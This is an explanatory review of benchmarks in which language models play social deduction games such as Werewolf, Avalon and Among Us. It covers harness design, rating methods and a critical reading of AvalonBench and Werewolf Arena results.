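# Benchmarks and simulation environments for language models playing social deduction games

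## The games, the players and the scores

In a social deduction game, also called a hidden-role game, every player holds a secret role on one of two opposing teams, and the players must infer who is on which team. In most of these games, the smaller team knows its own members from the start and tries to stay hidden, while members of the larger team don't know anyone else's team. Dimitry Davidoff devised the best-known one, Mafia, in Moscow in 1986. He was teaching psychology to school pupils and wanted a classroom activity that would fill a lot of time with very little preparation. In an email reproduced in Andrew Plotkin's *A Mind Game* (2010), he recalled noticing that the best secret for a class to guess was which pupils had an agreement with each other.

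Since 2023, researchers have had large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play social deduction games. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains the appeal of testing models on games in general. Models now score near the maximum on many fixed exams, whose questions may have leaked into the training data. Human and machine judges of open-ended answers are inconsistent and tend to favour long ones. A game, by contrast, gets harder as the opponents improve, and its rules determine who won. Werewolf and Avalon share these advantages with chess and add conversation, much of it from players with good reason to lie.

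### Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us

Werewolf is Mafia with a new theme, which Plotkin gave it after learning the game at a puzzlers' convention in 1997. In the rules of *A Mind Game*, two players are werewolves, one villager is the seer and everyone else is an ordinary villager. At night, while the other players' eyes are shut, the werewolves silently agree on a victim. The seer then points at one player and learns from the moderator whether that player is a werewolf. In the morning the victim reveals their role card and leaves the game. The survivors argue, and may claim anything, until a majority votes to kill someone, whose card is also revealed before the next night begins. The village wins once both werewolves are dead, and the werewolves win once they equal the surviving villagers in number. The seer's knowledge does the village little good until the seer shares it, but a seer who does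 so will very likely be killed that night, and a werewolf can pose as the seer and invent results. Many versions add a doctor, who protects one player each night. Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform on which language models play chess, poker and Werewolf, uses two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and four villagers.

In Avalon, the evil players sabotage quests rather than kill, and everyone stays in the game until the end. *AVALONBENCH* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) has language models play the five-player form, with three good players and two evil. The evil players, the Assassin and a Minion, know each other. On the good side, Merlin knows who is evil, but the two Servants don't. The game lasts at most five quests. For each quest, a leader proposes a team of a set size, and everybody votes on it openly. If a strict majority approves, each team member secretly chooses to pass or fail the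 quest, and a single fail is usually enough to make it fail. Otherwise, the role of leader passes to the next player, who proposes a team. Evil wins after three failed quests. After three successful ones, the Assassin names one player, and evil still wins if that player is Merlin. Merlin therefore has to guide the Servants without seeming to know who is evil, and a clever Servant tries to sound like Merlin. Under the published rules, as given in Dized's online rulebook *The Resistance*, evil also wins if five votes in a row fail within one round. In *AVALONBENCH*, the fifth team goes on the quest without a vote.

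Among Us is a video game set aboard a spaceship, so a text version has to simulate the ship as well as the conversation. *AMONGAGENTS* (Chi, Mao and Tang, 2024) uses a map of 14 rooms, each with two or three tasks. Most players are crewmates, who go from room to room completing a list of tasks. A few are impostors, who pretend to work, slip between unconnected rooms and kill crewmates. Players generally see only what happens in their own room, though anyone in the security room can check cameras elsewhere. When someone reports a body or presses the emergency button, all the living players move to the cafeteria for three rounds of discussion and a vote to eject one of them. The crew wins by finishing every task or ejecting every impostor. The impostors win if they get rid of the crewmates or time runs out. A crewmate who walks in on a killing has hard evidence, whereas an ordinary villager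 in Werewolf can rely only on the discussion, the votes and the list of the dead.

### One turn of play

A language model takes in text and returns text, and it keeps no memory of the game between calls. A program called the harness runs the game, writes each model's prompt, reads the reply and turns it into a move. The harness also replaces the moderator. When people play in person, they shut their eyes at night, and Plotkin advises them to hum or drum their fingers so that nobody hears a werewolf pointing. The harness keeps such information secret by filtering what each model receives. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe how Game Arena records every event in one log, marks who may see it, and sends each model only the entries its player is allowed to see.

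In Light and colleagues' Avalon, for example, suppose Player 1 is a Servant and this round's leader. The prompt opens with the rules of the game and the player's number, role and side. A list of who is good and who is evil comes next, but only for Merlin and evil players. The prompt then gives a summary of the earlier rounds, which the harness had prompted the model to write, and what the players have said in the current round. It ends with a question about which players, numbered 0 to 4, should go on the quest.

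The model replies in ordinary prose. In one logged example, the Servant dropped an earlier proposal and named Players 1 and 3, reasoning that this team would include both good and evil players. That is a bad reason for a good player, who wants a team with no evil players, but it doesn't affect the next step. A second language model call, the parser, receives the reply and a template to fill in, and returns only the two player numbers. The game engine then uses those numbers to set the proposed team and asks all five players to vote.

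The harness prompts for speech in a separate request. The leader speaks, the others add one sentence each in a fixed order, and the leader speaks again. Every player sees whatever a model writes at this point, and the models of 2023 revealed a good deal that they should have kept secret. One model playing the Minion wrote, "I will need to ensure that the quest fails." The harness may be partly responsible, since it asks for one public sentence and leaves no space in the reply for private thoughts.

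Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' harness, which is three years newer than Light and colleagues', has the model write private reasoning alongside each action and gives it the full log of what the player has seen. Light and colleagues used summaries because they estimated that the dialogue of a five-player game could reach 5,000 words, too much for GPT-3.5, one of the two models they tested. If a reply does not fit the required format, the Game Arena harness prompts the model again, up to a limit, after which the player forfeits the turn. A team can lose a vote or a night's investigation this way, so the final score partly reflects how well the model follows a format, not only how well it plays.

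### Filling the seats

A game of Werewolf has about eight players, and the tester wants to measure one model. Choosing the other players is the biggest decision in designing these tests, because it determines what a win means.

Light and colleagues had one model play the Assassin or a Servant and filled the other four seats with rule-based bots. They compared how often the model's side won with how often it won when a bot took the model's place. The win rate therefore measures how well one player's decisions work alongside and against fixed strategies. The bots take little compute and give every model the same test. However, they count the fails on each quest and ignore what anybody says, so persuasive speech doesn't help the model win. Listening may still help, because a separate language model writes the bots' lines and can give their roles away.

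In a whole-team match, one model takes every seat on one team and another model takes every seat on the other. *CaM-Wolf* (2026) tests its agents this way, having each play either the whole village or both werewolves against a standard reason-then-act agent running on GPT-4o. In Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, a Werewolf benchmark of seven models, every pair of models played ten matches with the roles balanced between them. A win in a whole-team match measures the joint strength of several copies of one model, including how well they work together. Some testers also play mirrored matches, in which the two models swap sides and start again from the same setup. Clocktower Radio's *Changelog* (2026), from a benchmark built on the related game Blood on the Clocktower, records that in April 2026 the developers fixed the random seed across both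 games of a pair so that both would start from the same random conditions.

Game Arena uses mixed tables, with different models randomly assigned to the eight seats, so a model's fellow werewolf may be its closest rival on the leaderboard. A win measures the whole team's performance, so rating a single model requires averaging over many games with changing teammates. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used 31,472 games to rate eight models. Mixed tables also test cooperation with unfamiliar partners, which isn't tested when a team consists of copies of the same model.

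### From wins to ratings

The simplest score is the win rate, games won divided by games played. In *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios*, Feng, Dou and colleagues (2024) found that a wide range of studies, including those on Werewolf and Avalon, used it as their primary measure, but judged it far from sufficient on its own. One of its faults is that it ignores the strength of the opposition, so winning 60% of games against strong models counts the same as winning 60% against weak ones.

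Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo worked out for chess players, correct for that. Each player has a number R, and the difference between two players' numbers gives the expected chance of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings give one half. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, ten to that power is about 0.56, and A should win 1/1.56 of the games, or about 64%. A lead of 200 points means about 76%, and one of 400 about 91%. Only differences count, so the zero point is arbitrary; Game Arena puts its weakest chess model at 0. In the classic procedure both ratings move after every game, by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was:

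new R_A = R_A + K(S − P)

S is 1 if A won and 0 if A lost, P is A's chance of winning as predicted by the first formula, and K scales the rating change. When K is 32, a player with a predicted 64% chance of winning gains about 12 points for a win and drops about 20 for a loss.

This suits human players, who improve and decline. A language model under test usually stays the same from the first game to the last, yet its final Elo rating depends on the order of the games. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, removes this dependence. It gives each player a positive strength s, and the probability that A beats B is s_A/(s_A + s_B). Substituting s = 10^(R/400) gives the Elo formula exactly, but Bradley–Terry ratings are fitted to all the results at once, by finding the ratings that make those results most probable. Clocktower Radio moved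 from Elo to Bradley–Terry in April 2026 and described the new ratings as similar but more stable. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use the method for chess, counting a draw as half a win.

Both methods rate all the players on a single scale. If A is rated 100 points above B, and B 100 above C, then A is rated 200 above C and is expected to beat it 76% of the time, even if their actual games against each other turn out differently. This assumption holds fairly well in chess, which has two players and almost equal sides, but less well in hidden-role games, for several reasons.

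The two sides do not have equal chances of winning. Light and colleagues also tried self-play, with GPT-3.5 in all five Avalon seats, and evil won 83.3% of 60 games. Under the Elo formula, that win rate corresponds to a gap of about 280 points, even though the same model played both sides. In Werewolf, the village can have the advantage. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview play all eight seats, the village won 73.4% of 500 games under the standard rules. Plotkin, who ran simulations of Werewolf, reports that the village is significantly weaker when the number of people in the circle, including the moderator, is even. A model that happens to draw the favoured side more often than its rivals will rank higher without playing any better. Mirrored matches, in which the models swap sides, solve this problem, but if one side nearly always wins, most pairs of games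 will end in one win each and reveal little about either model.

The two teams also need different abilities, since a werewolf has to keep up a lie through several days of questioning and a villager has to detect it. A single rating averages these abilities according to how often a model plays on each team. With two werewolves among eight players, a model at a mixed table plays for the village in about three quarters of its games, so it could be a poor liar and still rank near the top. For this reason, Foaster computes role-conditioned ratings, which are separate ratings for separate roles or sides, and *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) reports a model's win rates on the good team and on the werewolf team alongside the overall figure.

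The Elo formula compares two players, but Werewolf is a team game. To apply the formula, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues count every model on the winning team as having beaten every model on the losing team. A single game with two werewolves and six villagers can therefore yield twelve results, all from the same outcome. A villager that voted for the wrong player every day gets as much credit for a village win as the seer that found both werewolves.

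Over many random deals these free rides even out, but they shrink the measured differences between models. In Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' chess ratings, Gemini 3 Pro Preview stands 800 points above GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, which on the usual scale means winning about 99% of games. In their Werewolf Elo ratings, the same two models are first and last but only 151 points apart, which means winning about 70%. Shared results probably explain some of the smaller gap. Luck in the game may explain more, and the two models may also be closer in skill at Werewolf than at chess.

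A rating system that fits a game poorly can still rank the players correctly. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compared Elo with OpenSkill, a rating system for games with more than two players, and with their own equilibrium rating, which draws on win rates by role. All three put the eight models in the same order, though Elo separated the leaders less clearly. It rated Gemini 3 Flash Preview at 124 and GPT-5.2 at 122, with 95% confidence intervals (ranges built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples) that overlap almost entirely. All three methods used the same 31,472 games with randomly assigned roles, enough for most of the luck in role assignment to average out, so their agreement is weak evidence that plain Elo would do as well on a few dozen games.

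## AvalonBench: a language model among rule-based bots

Light and colleagues released AvalonBench in October 2023 and tested two models on it: GPT-3.5, which then ran ChatGPT, and Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. Both models are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The rule-based bots are still useful because they show how well a player can do in Avalon without using anything the other players say. A 2026 survey, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, still lists AvalonBench for its role-specific agents and baseline opponents.

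### The table and the altered rule

AvalonBench's five quests take two, three, two, three and three players, the same sizes that *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) lists for a five-player game. Light and colleagues note that people usually talk in no set order and interrupt each other. AvalonBench has a fixed speaking order, so if a later speaker accuses a player who isn't the leader, the accused player has to wait for the next discussion to answer.

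Speaking order can matter a good deal. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* describes experiments by Huang and Xiao in which language models played Mafia in groups of 8 to 46. In all nine line-ups tested, players found the hidden adversaries more often when they all spoke at once than when they stayed silent. Most of that advantage disappeared when they took turns.

AvalonBench automatically approves the fifth proposed team, which Light and colleagues say stops the game from going on forever. Under the published rules, as Dized gives them, evil wins on a fifth rejection. The change makes little difference among careful players, because the three good players are a majority of the five and can always approve the fifth team to avoid losing. It helps careless good players more, because they can no longer lose the game by voting no too often.

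### How the bots decide

The Servant bot works by elimination. Since the bot is good, two of the other four players must be evil, and it starts by treating the six possible pairs as equally likely. If a quest gets k fail votes, at least k members of the team are evil, so the bot eliminates every pair that would put fewer than k evil players on that team. It eliminates nothing after a quest with no fails, since an evil player may choose to pass.

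To judge a proposed team, the bot adds up the probabilities of the remaining pairs that would leave everyone on the team good. It proposes and approves only teams with the highest total. If two teams tie, it prefers one that contains the last successful team or is contained in it.

Light and colleagues give an example with players numbered 1 to 5. Player 1 is Merlin, Players 2 and 5 are evil, and Players 3 and 4 are Servants. Player 3, a bot, considers the six possible pairs of evil players among the other four. The first quest takes two players. A team of Player 3 and one other player has no evil members under three of the six pairs, a chance of one half, while a team of two other players has none under only one pair, a chance of one sixth. Player 3 therefore rejects every team that leaves it out.

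Suppose Players 1 and 2 go on the first quest anyway and one of them votes to fail it. At least one of them is evil, so Player 3 rules out 4 and 5 as the evil pair, since that would make 1 and 2 both good. Five pairs remain, each with probability one fifth. The second quest takes three players, and the teams that include Player 3 score as follows.

| Team | Evil pair that would make it clean | Chance that it is clean |
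|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 and 5 (struck out) | 0 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 2 and 5 | 1/5 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2 and 4 | 1/5 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1 and 5 | 1/5 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 1 and 4 | 1/5 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 1 and 2 | 1/5 |

Player 3 will accept any of the last five teams, but only the team of Players 1, 3 and 4 has no evil members. The failed quest has made Players 1 and 2 more suspicious. Each is evil in three of the five remaining pairs, while Players 4 and 5 are each evil in two. This doesn't help the bot choose, because it needs a team whose members are all good.

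The evil bots are simpler. The Minion proposes a team of itself and randomly chosen others, votes for any team with an evil player on it, and fails the quest unless the Assassin is also on the team. The Assassin behaves the same way but always fails the quest. Every quest that includes an evil player therefore gets exactly one fail, so when all the players are bots, a quest with no fails proves that the whole team is good. The Servant bot doesn't draw that conclusion and uses a successful quest only to break ties, so a better player has plenty of room to beat it.

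The Merlin bot proposes and approves only teams with no evil players. Light and colleagues admit that anyone watching the votes would soon notice this, but the Assassin bot ignores votes. After the good side completes three quests, the Assassin bot picks one of the three good players at random, so it finds Merlin a third of the time.

The bots' voting also makes the altered rule more important. If bots filled all five seats in the example, the team of Players 1 and 2 would get only the two evil votes, since Merlin rejects any team with an evil member and both Servants reject a first team that leaves them out. The team could go on the quest only as the fifth proposal. Nothing in the bots' instructions makes them approve a team because it is the fifth proposal, so under the published rules they would reject it and evil would win.

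In 1,000 games among bots alone, evil won 61.8%. It won 42.7% by failing three quests. In the other 57.3%, the Assassin had to find Merlin and guessed right a third of the time, which gave evil another 19.1% of all games. The good side won the remaining 38.2%. With the Assassin guessing at that success rate, even a good side that never lost a quest could expect to win only two games in three.

### The model's pipeline

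The model gets the same evidence about the quests as the bots. Light and colleagues gave it the result of each quest but not the record of votes, because the bots don't use votes. In the games with discussion, its input also includes what everyone has said.

The model's memory is a summary that it rewrites after each round. The harness sends the model its previous summary, the round's discussion and the quest result, and the model's reply becomes the new summary. The old text is discarded, so any mistake can carry forward. In one logged summary, Merlin correctly names Player 4 as the Minion but says that Player 1's role is still unknown, although Merlin had known who both evil players were from the start. The harness repeats this secret information in every prompt, so the model could still recover it, but the summary in the same prompt now contradicts it.

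The model uses a method called ReAct, reasoning in prose before it makes a move. In pilot runs, Light and colleagues found that passing this prose to a separate parser always produced a usable move, while the output of a single call was not consistently formatted. They used GPT-3.5 as the parser for both models, so Llama 2 was not penalized for being worse at filling in templates.

### What the models scored

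As a Servant, GPT-3.5 won 22.2% of its games with discussion and 11.1% without, against 38.2% when a bot held the seat. Llama 2 won 13.3% with discussion. (The samples were small, nominally 30 games for each GPT-3.5 setting and 10 for Llama 2, and 22.2% is not a whole number of wins out of 30.)

Light and colleagues also asked Servants to rate how likely each player was to be good, from 0 to 1, and counted any answer of 0.5 or more as "good". GPT-3.5 with discussion was right 76.0% of the time, slightly better than the bot's 71.8%. Light and colleagues concluded that the models could work out who was who from the conversation but couldn't turn that knowledge into good decisions. The measure is generous, however, because the prompt tells models to answer 0.5 when unsure. A model that is unsure about all five players, including itself, therefore marks them all as good and scores 60%. GPT-3.5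 without discussion scored 60.7%.

The results for the Assassin's seat look very different.

| Who plays the Assassin | Evil wins | By failing three quests | By killing Merlin | Correct guesses at Merlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 61.8% | 42.7% | 19.1% | 33.3% |
| GPT-3.5, no discussion | 26.7% | 20.0% | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| GPT-3.5, with discussion | 66.7% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama 2, with discussion | 30.0% | 0.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

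With discussion, GPT-3.5 won more often as the Assassin than the rule-based bot did, though it never won on quests. The good side completed three quests in every game, and all of evil's wins came from the final guess at Merlin's identity. The good bots ignore what anyone says, so the Assassin's own proposals, votes and quest choices must have caused the collapse in sabotage. GPT-3.5 was worse than the bot at sabotaging quests but far better at identifying Merlin when it could read the conversation. Without discussion, it guessed right much less often than the bot, which picks at random.

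### A Merlin who gives himself away

According to a footnote in AvalonBench, the language model under test also writes the bots' lines. When GPT-3.5 played the Assassin, it also wrote Merlin's lines, using a prompt that named Merlin as the role.

GPT-3.5 was very bad at keeping that secret. In the published transcripts, one Merlin leading a quest tells the other players that "as Merlin" he can provide valuable insight, and another begins his statement with his name and role. This happens partly because the prompt tells every player not to pretend to be another role. When an Assassin in these logs makes the final choice, it reasons only that Player 4 is Merlin and should therefore be killed.

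Light and colleagues suspected this themselves, and wrote that the models probably give away their identities quickly when they talk. Their 60 self-play games, with GPT-3.5 in every seat, are consistent with this. Evil won 83.3% of those games, 48.3% by sabotage and 35% by killing Merlin. The good side therefore completed three quests in 31 games, and the Assassin then found Merlin in 21 of them, or 68%, compared with 66.7% among the bots. The rate hardly changed with who made Merlin's decisions, as one would expect if the Assassin was relying on Merlin's words, which GPT-3.5 wrote in both cases.

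So the 66.7% is poor evidence that GPT-3.5 could deduce anything. It shows only that the model could usually pick out a player who had more or less confessed. The design also penalizes models that are good at hiding Merlin's role, because they write discreet lines for the Merlin bot and so give their own Assassin less to go on. The two models' scores can't be compared either, because Llama 2's Assassin heard a Merlin whose lines Llama 2 had written. Having the same model write the bots' lines in every test would have fixed this, just as using a single parser did for the moves. The same problem affects the 76.0% for deduction, since the model under test also spoke for the evil players whom the Servant was trying to identify.

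AvalonBench's firmest result comes from the games without discussion, which don't have this flaw. GPT-3.5 did much worse in them than a simple rule-based bot in both roles, scoring 11.1% to the bot's 38.2% in one and 26.7% to its 61.8% in the other.

### Avalon since 2023

Most later tests did not use bots. *Cooperation on the Fly* (2023) put language models in all seven seats of a larger game and studied whether a good leader could infer the other players' roles. *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon* (2023) had the model label each of six players in a long dialogue as good, evil or Merlin instead of playing the game. *Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (2023) introduced a better player, ReCon, which has the model consider what the others may be thinking and how they will see its actions.

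Giving a language model the Servant bot's elimination method turned out to be useful. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) starts with a puzzle that the bot would solve at once. Two of five players are evil. Alice and Bob go on a quest that fails, and so do Carol and Dave. Each pair must contain one of the two evil players, so Eve is good. The 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, failed to solve the puzzle.

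Rahimirad and colleagues' agent, GRAIL, uses a separate probability model to track how likely each player is to be evil. That model fixes the number of evil players at two and has learned from the records of more than 100,000 games. The language model writes GRAIL's messages, reads everyone else's, and can raise or lower GRAIL's suspicion of a player. Rahimirad and colleagues tested GRAIL in six-player whole-team matches, with four good players against two evil, no Merlin or assassination, and 20 games for each pairing. GRAIL won an average of 75% of its games as the good side against four kinds of evil team, compared with 71% for the full-size DeepSeek-R1 and 40% for OpenAI's o4-mini. It still won 75% when it used an 8-billion-parameter language model that could not adjust its suspicions. GRAIL's success against other language models therefore came mostly from counting, much as the Servant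 bot's does.

Rahimirad and colleagues also had three copies of an agent join one human on the good side against two humans playing evil, without telling the participants that any of the players were machines. The good side won 67% of 15 games with GRAIL and 27% of another 15 with o4-mini, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Against humans, GRAIL's beliefs about who was evil stayed less certain than they had against language models, and the conversation helped it more.

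Newer models also seem to hide Merlin's identity better. Ellawela ran 188 games in 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in every seat, and kept AvalonBench's automatic fifth team and leader-first speaking order. In the five-player games that varied only whether players remembered earlier games, evil won six out of ten both with and without memory. In the games with memory, the Assassin found Merlin once in five attempts. The rate with GPT-3.5 was two in three, but Ellawela's prompt tells Merlin to guide the team without revealing what he knows, so the difference may be due as much to the prompt as to the model. Five attempts are also very few, and in a separate set of 18 games the Assassin was right in most of its attempts, and in all of them at the highest reasoning setting.

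Those 18 games also suggest that models have become more patient saboteurs. An evil player can pass an early quest to earn trust, then fail a later one. This happened in 9 of the 12 games with GPT-5.1 set to medium or high reasoning effort. It happened in none of the 6 games at low effort, but in 27 of the 76 other five-player games that Ellawela ran at that setting.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the closest thing to a current ranking in AvalonBench's game in *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks*. They used the same five roles, with GPT-5.4 as the opponent. GPT-5.4 itself won 65% of games, Gemini 3.1 Pro 42%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B 40% each. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 13 or 14 points either way, so the differences among the last three are too small to rank them. An 8-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues had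 trained on the game won 39%, about the same as those three.

GPT-5.4's lead is doubtful too. It won 52% of its games on the good side and 92% on the evil side. If it was playing against copies of itself, these rates should add up to about 100%, because each game has one winning side, but they add up to 144%. Luck in a small sample could account for part of the excess. The other three models' results by role are more informative. All three won more often as evil than as good, and Gemini won only 10% of its games as Merlin.

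These experiments don't show how a current model would do in the original test. Ellawela, Rahimirad and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all filled the other seats with language models or people, so their win rates can't be compared with the bots' 38.2% and 61.8%. GPT-5.4 would very probably beat the Servant bot, whose method is simple and whose blind spots are easy to exploit.

Some of the newest work returns to the task AvalonBench gave its Servants, working out which side each player is on, and scores it separately from the game. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained models to infer each player's team from public transcripts of Avalon. Their accuracy improved across several model families, whereas training on the outcome of whole games was unstable. *AVCORP* (2026) is a stricter test than AvalonBench. It gives four frontier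 models 25 games and counts an answer as exact only if it names both evil players and nobody else, so a model can no longer score 60% by labelling everyone good.

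## Werewolf Arena: models bid for the right to speak

AvalonBench has its players speak in a fixed order, while *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) has them bid for each turn. Before every speech, each model states how strongly it wants to speak, and the highest bidder gets the turn. The researchers, who worked at Google, tested six models from Google and OpenAI. Newer models have replaced all six, so the rankings are outdated, but other researchers were still using the environment in 2026.

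### The game and what each player remembers

The eight players are two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and four villagers, as on Game Arena. The harness gives them first names drawn at random from a list of 17, in case models are biased for or against a particular name. Night and day follow the usual pattern, except that the seer learns a player's exact role and nobody leaves if the day's vote produces no majority.

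*Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) reuses Werewolf Arena's code. In this version, the two werewolves can't talk at night, so one of them picks the victim for both. Votes stay secret and, unlike in Plotkin's rules, the village never learns the role of a player who dies or leaves.

Each model's memory contains a record of game events and of any private information its role gives it, such as the seer's results. It also contains summaries the model writes at the end of each round of what mattered in the debate. Earlier researchers had noticed that, early in the game, models tended to choose the first or last name on a list, so the harness shuffles the names before each vote and night action.

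Bailis and colleagues also ran a simulation to see how much the village depends on talking. When players shared no information and voted at random, except that werewolves never voted for each other, the village won 1.2% of 100,000 games. Much of this failure comes from the majority rule, because seven random votes seldom put four on the same player, so on most days nobody is voted out.

In a second version, a seer who finds a werewolf announces it at once, and everyone believes the seer. Bailis and colleagues report that the village won every game, but their published pseudocode can't produce that result. The pseudocode has the werewolves kill before the seer investigates, so the seer dies on the first night in about 15% of games, and the village goes back to voting at random.

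### How the bidding works

Before each turn, the harness gives every model its memories and the debate so far, and asks it to choose a number.

| Bid | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | I would rather watch and listen |
| 1 | I have some general thoughts |
| 2 | I have something important and specific to add |
| 3 | I urgently need to speak next |
| 4 | Someone has addressed me directly and I must answer |

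The highest bidder speaks. If several players tie, the harness draws one at random, with better odds for anyone the previous speaker mentioned. Everyone then bids for the next turn, and the debate ends after eight turns.

In one logged debate, the seer has just named Ginger as a werewolf. Ginger and Jackson, the other werewolf, both bid 4, and everyone else bids 0 or 2. The draw between them favours Ginger because the seer mentioned her. If she wins and calls the seer a liar, the seer can bid 4 to answer. Jackson may well bid 4 again, but the draw would now favour the seer. The accusation, denial and reply would take up three of the day's eight turns, while a villager who has something specific to add and honestly bids 2 would still be waiting to speak.

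The scale mixes how much a player has to contribute, which sets bids from 0 to 3, with whether somebody has spoken to it, which calls for a 4. A seer who has found a werewolf but has not been addressed should therefore bid 3, and will lose the turn to a villager answering a trivial question. Models can also ignore the scale's wording, as Jackson seems to have done when he bid 4 to defend somebody else. High bids carry no penalty, since Fauchard and colleagues note that players have no budget and can bid any number on every turn.

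The 2024 models mostly bid 0 at the start of the debate, when there was little to discuss, and more players sought a turn as it went on. Players whom the last speaker had mentioned bid 4 about 40% of the time throughout.

### Bidding compared with a fixed order

*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, from 2023, uses a typical fixed speaking order. Under its prompt, the survivors among seven players each speak once a day, in order from player 0 to player 6. Player 0 can't respond to anything said that day, while player 6 can respond to everything but can't be answered until the next day. Players also can't choose to stay quiet.

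Bidding lets researchers see when a seer decides to share a result, whether an accused player answers at once, and who defends that player. Early turns are especially valuable. After each speech, Bailis and colleagues asked all the players how they would vote at that point, without counting these votes or storing them in the players' memories. On average, a majority had agreed on a target between the second and fifth speeches.

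However, bidding adds another source of variation. One random draw can decide whether the village hears a denial or a second accusation while players are still making up their minds. A model's share of the debate also depends on how it interprets the five bid levels, which may have little to do with how well it plays. Because there are only eight turns, a model that bids high takes turns away from its opponents. A fixed speaking order avoids this problem but favors some seats over others.

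### The tournament

Bailis and colleagues used whole-team matches. They tested three Google models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash) and three OpenAI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5). Within each company's group, every pair of models played ten games, with each model playing each side five times, and each model also played five games against itself. The best model from each group then met in a ten-game final, bringing the total to 100 games. Only the final matched a Google model against an OpenAI model, so the results can't be used to rank all six.

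Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than both other Gemini models, whether playing as the villagers or the werewolves. GPT-4 was slightly ahead of GPT-4o. In the final, Gemini 1.5 Pro was stronger overall, especially as the villagers. But each model played only five games on each side of a pairing, so a single game changed its win rate on that side by 20 percentage points. Bailis and colleagues warn that the results may not be statistically robust.

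In self-play, each side won between 40% and 60% of games with every model except GPT-3.5. "Werewolf Arena" interprets this as a sign that neither side had a built-in advantage. Each model played five games, so a win rate in this range means the village won two or three.

"Werewolf Arena" attributes the result of the final mostly to the models' speaking styles. Gemini 1.5 Pro made short speeches and used jokes, sarcasm and complaints. One of its werewolves, sounding tired of a villager's questions, asked whether he had found a werewolf detector on Amazon. GPT-4 made longer, more formal speeches about working together. Its werewolves tended to hint rather than accuse, for example by wondering aloud whether somebody had felt cornered by another player's questions. The Gemini villagers treated these long, indirect speeches as suspicious.

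GPT-4 also talked more. Its two werewolves took an average of 3.13 turns per round between them, against 1.75 for Gemini's, and its villagers took 6.25 against 4.86. Bailis and colleagues suggest that the Gemini villagers did well partly because GPT-4's werewolves gave them so much to examine. If so, GPT-4's high bids contributed to its losses, and the two models' results might have been closer in a game where everybody spoke equally often.

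Bailis and colleagues observed that both models seemed good at using differences in style to identify the other team. In a whole-team match, the werewolves are the only players running on the other model, so a Gemini villager could find them by noticing who sounded different, without catching anybody in a lie. GPT-4's werewolves would have been much less conspicuous among GPT-4 villagers. Mixed tables solve this problem because style no longer shows which team a player is on. Mirrored matches don't, because the werewolves still sound different after the models swap sides, and a model with a distinctive style is at a greater disadvantage.

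### When seers speak

Bailis and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro read the logs and mark each time a seer publicly revealed its own role or another player's. Rounds in the table are numbered from 0.

| Model | Average round of first reveal | Reveals that named a werewolf | Named werewolves whom the village exiled | Reveals that got the seer exiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.67 | 61.1% | 54.5% | 5.6% |
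| Gemini Pro | 0.11 | 26.7% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini Flash | 0.33 | 14.3% | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4 | 2.00 | 75.0% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.33 | 55.0% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.00 | 38.5% | 20.0% | 23.1% |

GPT-4's seers waited the longest to reveal themselves, on average until the third round, and three quarters of their reveals named a werewolf. Bailis and colleagues read the delay as a way of staying alive and gathering information. Part of the high success rate follows from the delay itself, because a seer who survives to the third day has investigated up to three players and is more likely to have found a werewolf. The percentages also leave out any seer who waits and dies on the second night without revealing anything.

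Werewolf Arena also argues that GPT-4 and GPT-4o were believed most often because they timed their reveals well. The table doesn't support this. Gemini Pro's seers nearly always spoke in the first round, and the village exiled 75.0% of the werewolves they named, more than for GPT-4. The percentages also come from very small counts. Gemini Pro's are consistent with 15 reveals that named four werewolves, three of whom the village exiled, and Gemini Flash's with seven reveals that named only one.

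The villagers who decided whether to believe a seer ran on the same model as the seer, so even with more games, the table would not separate how persuasive the seers were from how trusting the villagers were. GPT-4o's 90.9% could mean that it argues well, that it is easily convinced, or both.

### Later experiments in the same environment

*Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* (Nakamori, Huang and Cheng, 2025) used Werewolf Arena to test a new prompting method, in which agents estimate each player's role and then choose between supporting likely allies and attacking likely opponents. With GPT-4o mini and the original prompts on both sides, the village won 60% of games. The village won 73% when only it used the new method, and the werewolves' win rate rose from 40% to 60% when only they used it. Each setting had 30 games, so even the larger gain, from 12 wins to 18,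 could easily be due to chance. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the method helped the werewolves again, but the village did best with the original prompts.

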